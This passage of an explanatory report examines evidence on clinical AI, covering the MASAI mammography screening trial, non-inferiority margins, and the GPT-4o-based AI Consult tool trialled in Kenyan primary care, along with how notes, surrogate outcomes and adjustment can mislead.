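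In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |

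Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read mammograms both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was lower with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Radiologists who rely on the software's marks may look less carefully at unmarked areas, which could explain the difference. But this is a subgroup result with a wide confidence interval. A typical radiologist in the subgroup also used the software for 93% of mammograms, so the comparison depends on the small and perhaps unusual share read without it.

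Both studies were observational, so radiologists may have used the software more for difficult images. The two groups of women also differed. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 83% of mammograms read with the software were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, age, and time since the last mammogram. Confounding could still hide a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible in over 600,000 mammograms.

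Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that the software would become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems. By 2015, the US was spending more than $400 million a year on it.

### Deep learning and another round of tests on records

Newer systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labelled images which patterns indicate cancer. The Swedish trial used one such system, Transpara. Lång and colleagues report that its makers developed it using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and more than 10,000 marked cancers, including some that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms.

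These systems do well on past mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, puts their average AUC at about 0.89. The 95% prediction interval is 0.73 to 0.96, so the software's ability to rank examinations in a new programme could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which the AUC was 0.93. The researchers calculated that using software to filter out low-risk examinations could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and miss only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

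*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the study counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. Its scores had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold, a problem they had not found when testing on old mammograms.

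### How MASAI divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries struggle to find enough radiologists to do this. MASAI, the Swedish trial, tested whether software could safely replace much of the second reading. It enrolled women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. The image archive randomly assigned each examination to one of two reading procedures after the X-ray, so neither the woman nor the person taking the image knew which procedure would be used.

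In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the score before reading the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. The software flagged the 1% of examinations it rated riskiest, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

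In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In both groups, radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting and made the final decision on every recall. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. A radiologist who knows that cancer is unlikely should recall fewer healthy women, and one who knows that the risk is high should look more closely. A test of the software alone can't measure this effect, which depends on the radiologist.

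### More cancers with less reading

The first report, in 2023, was a safety check on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The AI group required 44% fewer readings. Its detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 women, well above the 3 per 1,000 at which the investigators could have stopped the trial.

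The software sorted the women well. The examinations with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, contained 208 of the 244 cancers. About three quarters of the women, 30,464 in all, had a score of 7 or less, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. However, these figures leave out any cancer that both the software and the single radiologist missed. Such a cancer could show up later as an interval cancer, so the investigators made interval cancers the trial's main outcome.

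*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the whole trial of 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
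| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancer detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false positives. The advantage had been 20% in the first report, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software better. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had fewer detected cases of invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than the control group (31 versus 40), but this difference may be due to chance.

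### What the 20% margin allows

The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new approach is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The investigators set the margin at 20%, accepting that AI might lead to somewhat more interval cancers in exchange for less reading. Applied to the control group's rate, this margin allowed the AI group up to 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 35 extra cases per 100,000.

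The whole confidence interval has to lie below 1.20 to show non-inferiority and below 1.00 to show a reduction. Three invented results illustrate the difference.

| Trial | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Non-inferior? | Reduction shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | yes | no |
| Invented, much larger | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98) | yes | yes |
| Invented, smaller | 0.88 (0.60 to 1.29) | no | no |
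| Invented, slightly worse | 1.10 (1.02 to 1.19) | yes | no, an increase |

The same ratio of 0.88 supports three different conclusions, depending on the size of the trial. In the last row, the new approach is non-inferior even though the trial shows that it causes more interval cancers, because the increase is within the margin.

MASAI's data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference was 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial met its margin narrowly. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Recalculating with 84 in the AI group raises the upper limit from 1.18 to 1.21, and the trial would have missed its margin.

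Many reports nonetheless presented the 12% reduction as established. AusDoc did so in its headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) referred to "significant decreases". A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave the figure without a confidence interval. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, writing that the trial "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026).

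The 12% reduction is the trial's best estimate and may be real. But to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size at these rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group, more than ten times as many as MASAI had. The reported 27% fall in interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes is also uncertain. It is based on 43 cases against 59, which gives a ratio of 0.73 with a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08.

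### From cancers detected to deaths

Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer. Deaths take many years to accumulate, so trials measure earlier outcomes, improvements in which should lead to fewer deaths. These outcomes are cancers detected, interval cancers and advanced cancers, listed from least to most closely linked to deaths.

The number of cancers detected is the quickest outcome to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms before the woman died of something else. Finding one of these, which is called overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate, but the woman has surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need.

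MASAI's totals show why detection alone is hard to interpret. Screen-detected and interval cancers together came to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. AI doesn't cause cancer, so in a randomised trial the extra 65 must be, apart from chance, cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later or never have come to light. Longer follow-up of both groups could separate these explanations, because the control group would catch up if AI had found cancers earlier, whereas a lasting gap would probably reflect overdiagnosis.

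Each group had three cases of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. The AI group had 12 more cases of the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive, and nine more of the middle grade. This is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and some of those might never have caused harm.

Overdiagnosis can inflate sensitivity too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so the AI group's figure is 338/420, or 80.5%. Even with 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement over the control group's 73.8% therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity whether or not it benefits patients.

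Interval cancers are better evidence, because finding harmless cancers at screening doesn't reduce their number. They also tend to be more aggressive. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, called their rate a "very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Finding more cancers at screening doesn't guarantee fewer interval cancers. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more, but Lång and colleagues note that studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

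MASAI gives only an early indication of AI's effect on advanced cancers. The AI group had 82 tumours larger than 2 cm and the control group had 96, counting those found at screening and between screenings. The same method as before gives a ratio of 0.85, with an interval of about 0.63 to 1.14. The trial covered a single round of screening and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A clearer effect might appear in later rounds if AI does find dangerous cancers earlier.

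A held-out test can only measure detection, and even then it shows only which cancers the software would flag. In earlier retrospective studies of the version used in MASAI, 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10 at the previous screening. If radiologists had found all of those, interval cancers would have fallen by almost half, a drop well outside the trial's confidence interval.

A high score does not establish that a woman has cancer. In MASAI, 7.2% of women in the AI group scored 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. They had instructions to recall women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have overwhelmed the clinics. In other cases, the mammogram may have shown no sign of cancer that a person could see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval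 breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at 119 mammograms taken before interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

### Why the two generations gave different results

At least four changes could explain MASAI's success, and the most obvious is better software. The older system marked something on most normal mammograms, while Transpara put 85% of the detected cancers in the trial's first report into the highest-scoring 7% of examinations.

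One difference is when the software was used. Computer-aided detection added marks after the radiologist had finished reading, so it could only add work. In MASAI, the software's score determined how many radiologists would read the image, and they used it to gauge how suspicious to be before they started. Marks were available only for the highest-scoring 30% or so of examinations, so radiologists had fewer false marks to dismiss.

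The two studies also used different comparisons. Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without software in the US, where one radiologist usually reads each image. MASAI compared its AI procedure with reading by two radiologists, which is a harder standard to beat. *Screening mammography*, a Danish study of 54,808 women, reported a sensitivity of 65.6% for the first reader, 61.6% for the second and 72.0% for their consensus. MASAI's higher detection is more impressive because the comparison was with two radiologists. But a clinic with one radiologist per image has no second reading to remove, so it can't expect the 44% reduction in readings.

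In 2008, Gilbert and colleagues published a British trial of the older software that also used two radiologists as the comparison. One radiologist with computer-aided detection found about as many cancers as two without it, but recalled slightly more women. The older software therefore looked better as a replacement for a second radiologist than as an addition to a single one, though it did not come close to MASAI's 29% increase in detection.

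Finally, the radiologists may have used the output differently. Most of those in MASAI had more than five years' experience, all worked at one unit, and they knew they were in a trial. They rejected a large share of the software's warnings, which helped to keep false positives down. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI over time, and a trial that ended recruitment after 20 months can't rule that out. Like PETRUSHKA, MASAI tested a package, in this case triage, scores and marks, rather than each part separately.

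### Other randomised screening trials

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one system, had shown higher cancer detection with AI, and called for a repeat in another health system. England has started recruiting for a much larger trial, called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will take three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Women in England usually wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers should occur per woman than in Sweden, which would make a difference easier to detect.

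In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, AI software identified 1,315 women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. The trial compared those offered an MRI scan with those who were not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results after 27 months. The main outcome was an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without.

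This outcome is a good choice because finding more harmless cancers can't improve it. The difference is large but rests on few cases, about three against 17 if the groups were the same size. Because the trial randomised only the use of MRI, it shows that MRI helps women whom this software selects, but it doesn't show whether the software selects them better than a simpler rule would.

The investigators compared their result with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE. This suggests that AI is better than breast density at finding the women who benefit from MRI, but the trials studied different populations. A direct test would randomly assign women to selection by AI or by density, offer the same number of MRI scans in each group, and count interval cancers among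 everyone screened.

Mammography trials can use deaths as an outcome when the women are at higher risk. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, which involved no AI, followed women who had already had breast cancer. After a median of 5.7 years, 61 women in the annual group and 55 in the less frequent group had died of breast cancer. Five-year breast cancer survival was 98.1% in the annual group and 98.3% in the less frequent group, so less frequent mammograms were non-inferior at the trial's 3% margin. If that means three percentage points, the margin would have allowed deaths to more than double, from about 1.9% to 4.9%. The hazard ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.32, is much more reassuring than the finding of non-inferiority alone.

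## A language model checking consultations in Kenya: better notes, no proven change in outcomes

AI Consult, a tool for primary care in Kenya, analyses only what the clinician has typed, whereas MASAI's software analysed the same X-rays as the radiologists. Researchers have judged AI Consult partly by grading the clinicians' notes, which makes its results unusually hard to interpret. In a randomised trial, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that their patients fared better.

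Penda Health, the company that uses the tool, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat everything from colds to chest pain. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

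### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text that can write a response to almost any written input. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medication, and clicks elsewhere, the record system sends the model everything entered so far except details that identify the patient. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

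A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the plan unchanged. If the officer changes something, the model checks the record again.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

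Njeri gave NPR an example of the tool at its best. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect.

### The 2025 study of rated errors

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study covered almost 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. The tool also ran in the background for clinicians without access, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

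For the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as those without it, in 35% to 40% of visits. To increase use, Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

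A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results come from the period after the push began.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 28 |
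| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

The physicians who rated the visits applied varying standards. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreements shouldn't favour either group, but they make the error rates themselves uncertain. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

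### Better notes or better care

Someone rating the notes can judge whether the recorded diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the recorded treatment fits the diagnosis, but can't tell from the notes whether the clinician examined the patient properly or whether the record is true.

Suppose an officer checks a feverish child for a stiff neck and fast breathing, finds neither, and sends the child home with paracetamol without writing down the checks. AI Consult flags the missing details and the officer adds them. A physician who reads the note later will give it a higher score, although the child received the same care. In another visit, the officer cancels an unnecessary antibiotic because of an alert, which improves both the score and the care.

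Some of the study's results suggest that better documentation accounts for part of the gain. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which are often missing details. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two newer OpenAI models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to pass one language model's checks, so another model might be expected to rate those notes favourably.

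But better documentation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups. The physicians also found fewer wrong medications in the tool group, and writing more detailed notes doesn't usually correct a wrong prescription. Visits in that group also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, though clinicians could have spent the extra time either examining patients or typing.

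When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

### What physicians saw in the same patients

A study in Nigeria dealt with the problem of notes by having a physician examine every patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then saw and treated the patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was the revised one.

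Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. That share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The researchers also asked academic physicians, who had not met the patients, to review the notes for 59 of these cases. The two groups of reviewers disagreed about the plans.

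| Reviewers of the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 15.8 points fewer |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 3.6 points fewer (not significant) |

After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more laboratory tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and each set of extra tests found one patient with the condition. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Their plans for treating these three conditions were no more appropriate than before.

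Much of the disagreement between the academic reviewers and the on-site physicians was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic reviewers, who were more highly trained, may have been right to value treating it. The on-site physicians may have known that it wasn't the main problem, or doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment. The 59 cases were selected because the original plan looked harmful or the revision had made a large difference, so they may not be typical. Still, a favourable review of notes is weaker evidence than it appears if physicians who have met the patients can't see the improvement. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

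### The randomised trial

The trial of AI Consult ran at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues explain that they randomised clinical officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned from the tool could not forget its advice when seeing the next patient. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

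The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which combined patient outcomes (returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and death) with process measures (a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription). Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. None of the assistants, physicians or patients knew which officers had the tool.

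| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw counts, but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR reported only the adjusted estimate, as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

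### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

The odds ratio calculated from the raw counts is 1.08. It is not adjusted for differences between patients, and the two groups came largely from different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Kawangware, the numbers were 329 and 24. The eight clinics where the tool group outnumbered the comparison group supplied 70% of the tool group's patients but only 32% of the comparison group's.

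If treatment fails more often at those eight clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the tool group will have more failures even if the tool helps. In the invented trial below, which has a similar split, the tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth at every clinic.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics with sicker patients | 196 of 7,000 (2.8%) | 105 of 3,000 (3.5%) |
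| Other clinics | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 105 of 7,000 (1.5%) |
| All clinics | 232 of 10,000 (2.3%) | 210 of 10,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures at both kinds of clinic but appears to increase them overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The arithmetic is the same as for the fit and frail transplant patients, except that here chance created the imbalance. An average of about six officers per clinic took part, so a random draw could easily put most of a clinic's busiest officers in the same group. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising officers in small blocks, but don't mention balancing the groups within each clinic, which Penda had done for the 2025 study.

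The adjusted analysis largely compared patients within the same clinic and also allowed for differences between officers. If one busy officer's patients often return with unresolved symptoms, the raw count includes every return, but the adjusted analysis can attribute some of them to that officer instead of to the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for clinic and officer, which clearly could affect the outcome. But the article gives the number of patients at each clinic and not the number of failures, so readers can't check how much of the change from 1.08 to 0.77 comes from adjusting for clinic. A result that depends this much on adjustment deserves more caution than one that is visible in the raw counts. When the researchers adjusted for further factors, such as the patient's age and the officer's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). All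 these estimates are consistent with the tool having no effect.

### Diagnoses, prescriptions and red alerts

The trial confirmed that officers with the tool wrote better notes. The Kenyan physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for completeness.

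The prescribing measures did not improve in the same way. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and the share treated correctly was similar. Six of 30 antimalarial prescriptions in the tool group went to patients without a positive malaria test, compared with seven of 29 in the other group. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve either. Most of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest change. But if the tool had greatly improved actual treatment as well as the written plans, these measures would probably show some sign of it.

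After adjustment, antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, and running the model cost four cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the four cents don't include the cost of building the software or training staff.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
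| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. That figure may overstate how often officers passed up good advice about serious problems, because the panel read the record afterwards, while the officer had met the patient and may have had reasons that were never written down. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything and couldn't keep medicine down.

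The review also covers only alerts that the model raised, so it shows that most red alerts were sensible but not how many serious problems the model missed. In the 2025 study, the panel found a diagnostic error in about 20% of visits where the model's last rating of the diagnosis was green.

### Three ways to read the result

One reading is that the tool improves notes but does little for patients. The raw failure rates were almost the same in both groups, prescribing hardly changed, and patients were equally satisfied. The Nigerian study also found better-looking plans but little real improvement. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change few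 outcomes.

The tool may also have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study suggests that this target was very ambitious. Without the tool, the panel found treatment errors in about 570 of every 1,000 visits, but only about 20 of every 1,000 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, at least 96% of errors led to no recorded failure. The tool removed about 72 errors per 1,000 visits. If these were typical errors, removing them would prevent two or three failures per 1,000 patients, a reduction of about 13%. The benefit could be larger if the tool is best at catching dangerous mistakes.

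The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. This makes a large benefit unlikely but is quite compatible with a smaller, useful one. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also showed fewer failures with the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes the clinics look more alike and their agreement less persuasive.

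Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's paper says it would take more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death. For treatment failure, the usual sample-size formula, with the trial's allowance for patients who share an officer, gives about 40,000 patients to detect a reduction as large as the trial's estimate and about 130,000 to detect a reduction of 13%.

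The third reading is that the tool works but officers didn't use it enough, which diluted any benefit. Officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts the panel reviewed. In the earlier study, Penda's coaching and rankings had roughly halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, but the researchers added no new incentives to use the tool in the trial.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics and with a workforce of about the same size, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid common mistakes. If they remembered what they learned, some officers in the comparison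 group were probably still avoiding those mistakes without the tool.

But higher uptake helps only if clinicians accept the right advice. In Nigeria, 53% of the model's suggested changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Of the changes that health workers accepted, 58% would have done so, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. In Kenya, the panel approved of most red alerts, so higher uptake might do more good there.

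The second and third readings can both be true, and together they seem the most plausible account of the trial. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it doesn't show whether the tool prevents a few failures per 1,000 patients or none.

### When a patient outcome also misleads

The trial's main outcome reflects patients' health more directly than a rating of the notes does, but a tool that improved prescribing could raise the measured rate of treatment failure. The trial counted a return with unresolved symptoms as a failure, and a patient with a viral infection who is rightly refused an antibiotic may be more likely to come back. In the 2025 study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%).

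Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. Finding a heart defect in an infant, or high blood pressure in an adult, may prevent serious illness years later without changing anything within two weeks. Process measures are useful in such cases if other research has already shown that the process helps patients. For example, researchers can count how many people with high blood pressure start an effective drug, because trials have shown that treating it prevents strokes. There is no comparable evidence that higher scores for note completeness lead to better health.

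### Good answers that users fail to use

AI Consult's users at least don't have to work out what to ask it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study that shows how much can go wrong when members of the public have to do this themselves. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and answered questions about what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, including GPT-4o. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

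When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it, and testing the models alone would not have revealed either problem.

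Clinical officers know much more about which symptoms matter, and AI Consult reads their notes automatically. But the tool still depends on a person to collect the facts and act on its answer. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the quality of those facts matters by giving their model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model's suggestions about laboratory tests improved somewhat, but on average it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

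### What a newer model would change

GPT-4o was no longer the best model available when the trial began, and newer models are now much better. Penda chose it partly for speed, since advice is of little use once the officer has moved on. A newer model could spot problems that GPT-4o missed, raise fewer false alarms and handle unusual cases better, so the trial doesn't show how much a tool built on a current model could achieve.

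A better model would not by itself supply facts that the officer never recorded, make officers follow advice, or make treatment failure more common and so easier to study. More than nine in ten of the red alerts the panel reviewed were already appropriate, so for those alerts, more of the potential benefit was lost after the model gave its advice than through faults in the advice itself.

How advice is presented can matter as much as its quality. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a source that supported it, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%), but those who had been right resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down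 from 92%).

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician.

| | Model right in 80 of 100 | Model right in 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting source | 27 answers corrected, 2 spoiled | 14 corrected, 5 spoiled |
| With a supporting source | 62 corrected, 13 spoiled | 31 corrected, 39 spoiled |

Persuasive advice nearly doubles the net gain with the better model, from about 26 answers to 49, but turns a small gain into a loss with the worse one. A newer model could therefore justify encouraging officers to follow AI Consult more often. They would then also be less likely to catch the model's remaining mistakes.

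## How to compare a tool with physicians prospectively

A larger trial could determine whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures, but only if its investigators first check that the software works on live data, choose the right comparison, and account for clinicians who learn from the tool or stop using it.

### Running the tool silently

A model that does well on past records can fail in use for reasons as mundane as a timestamp. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 14:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 14:50. If the database stores the result under the time of the sample, a test on past records lets the model use it at 14:00, 50 minutes before anyone could have known it. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data with its output hidden from clinicians, so it has to make its 14:00 prediction without the result, as it would in real use.

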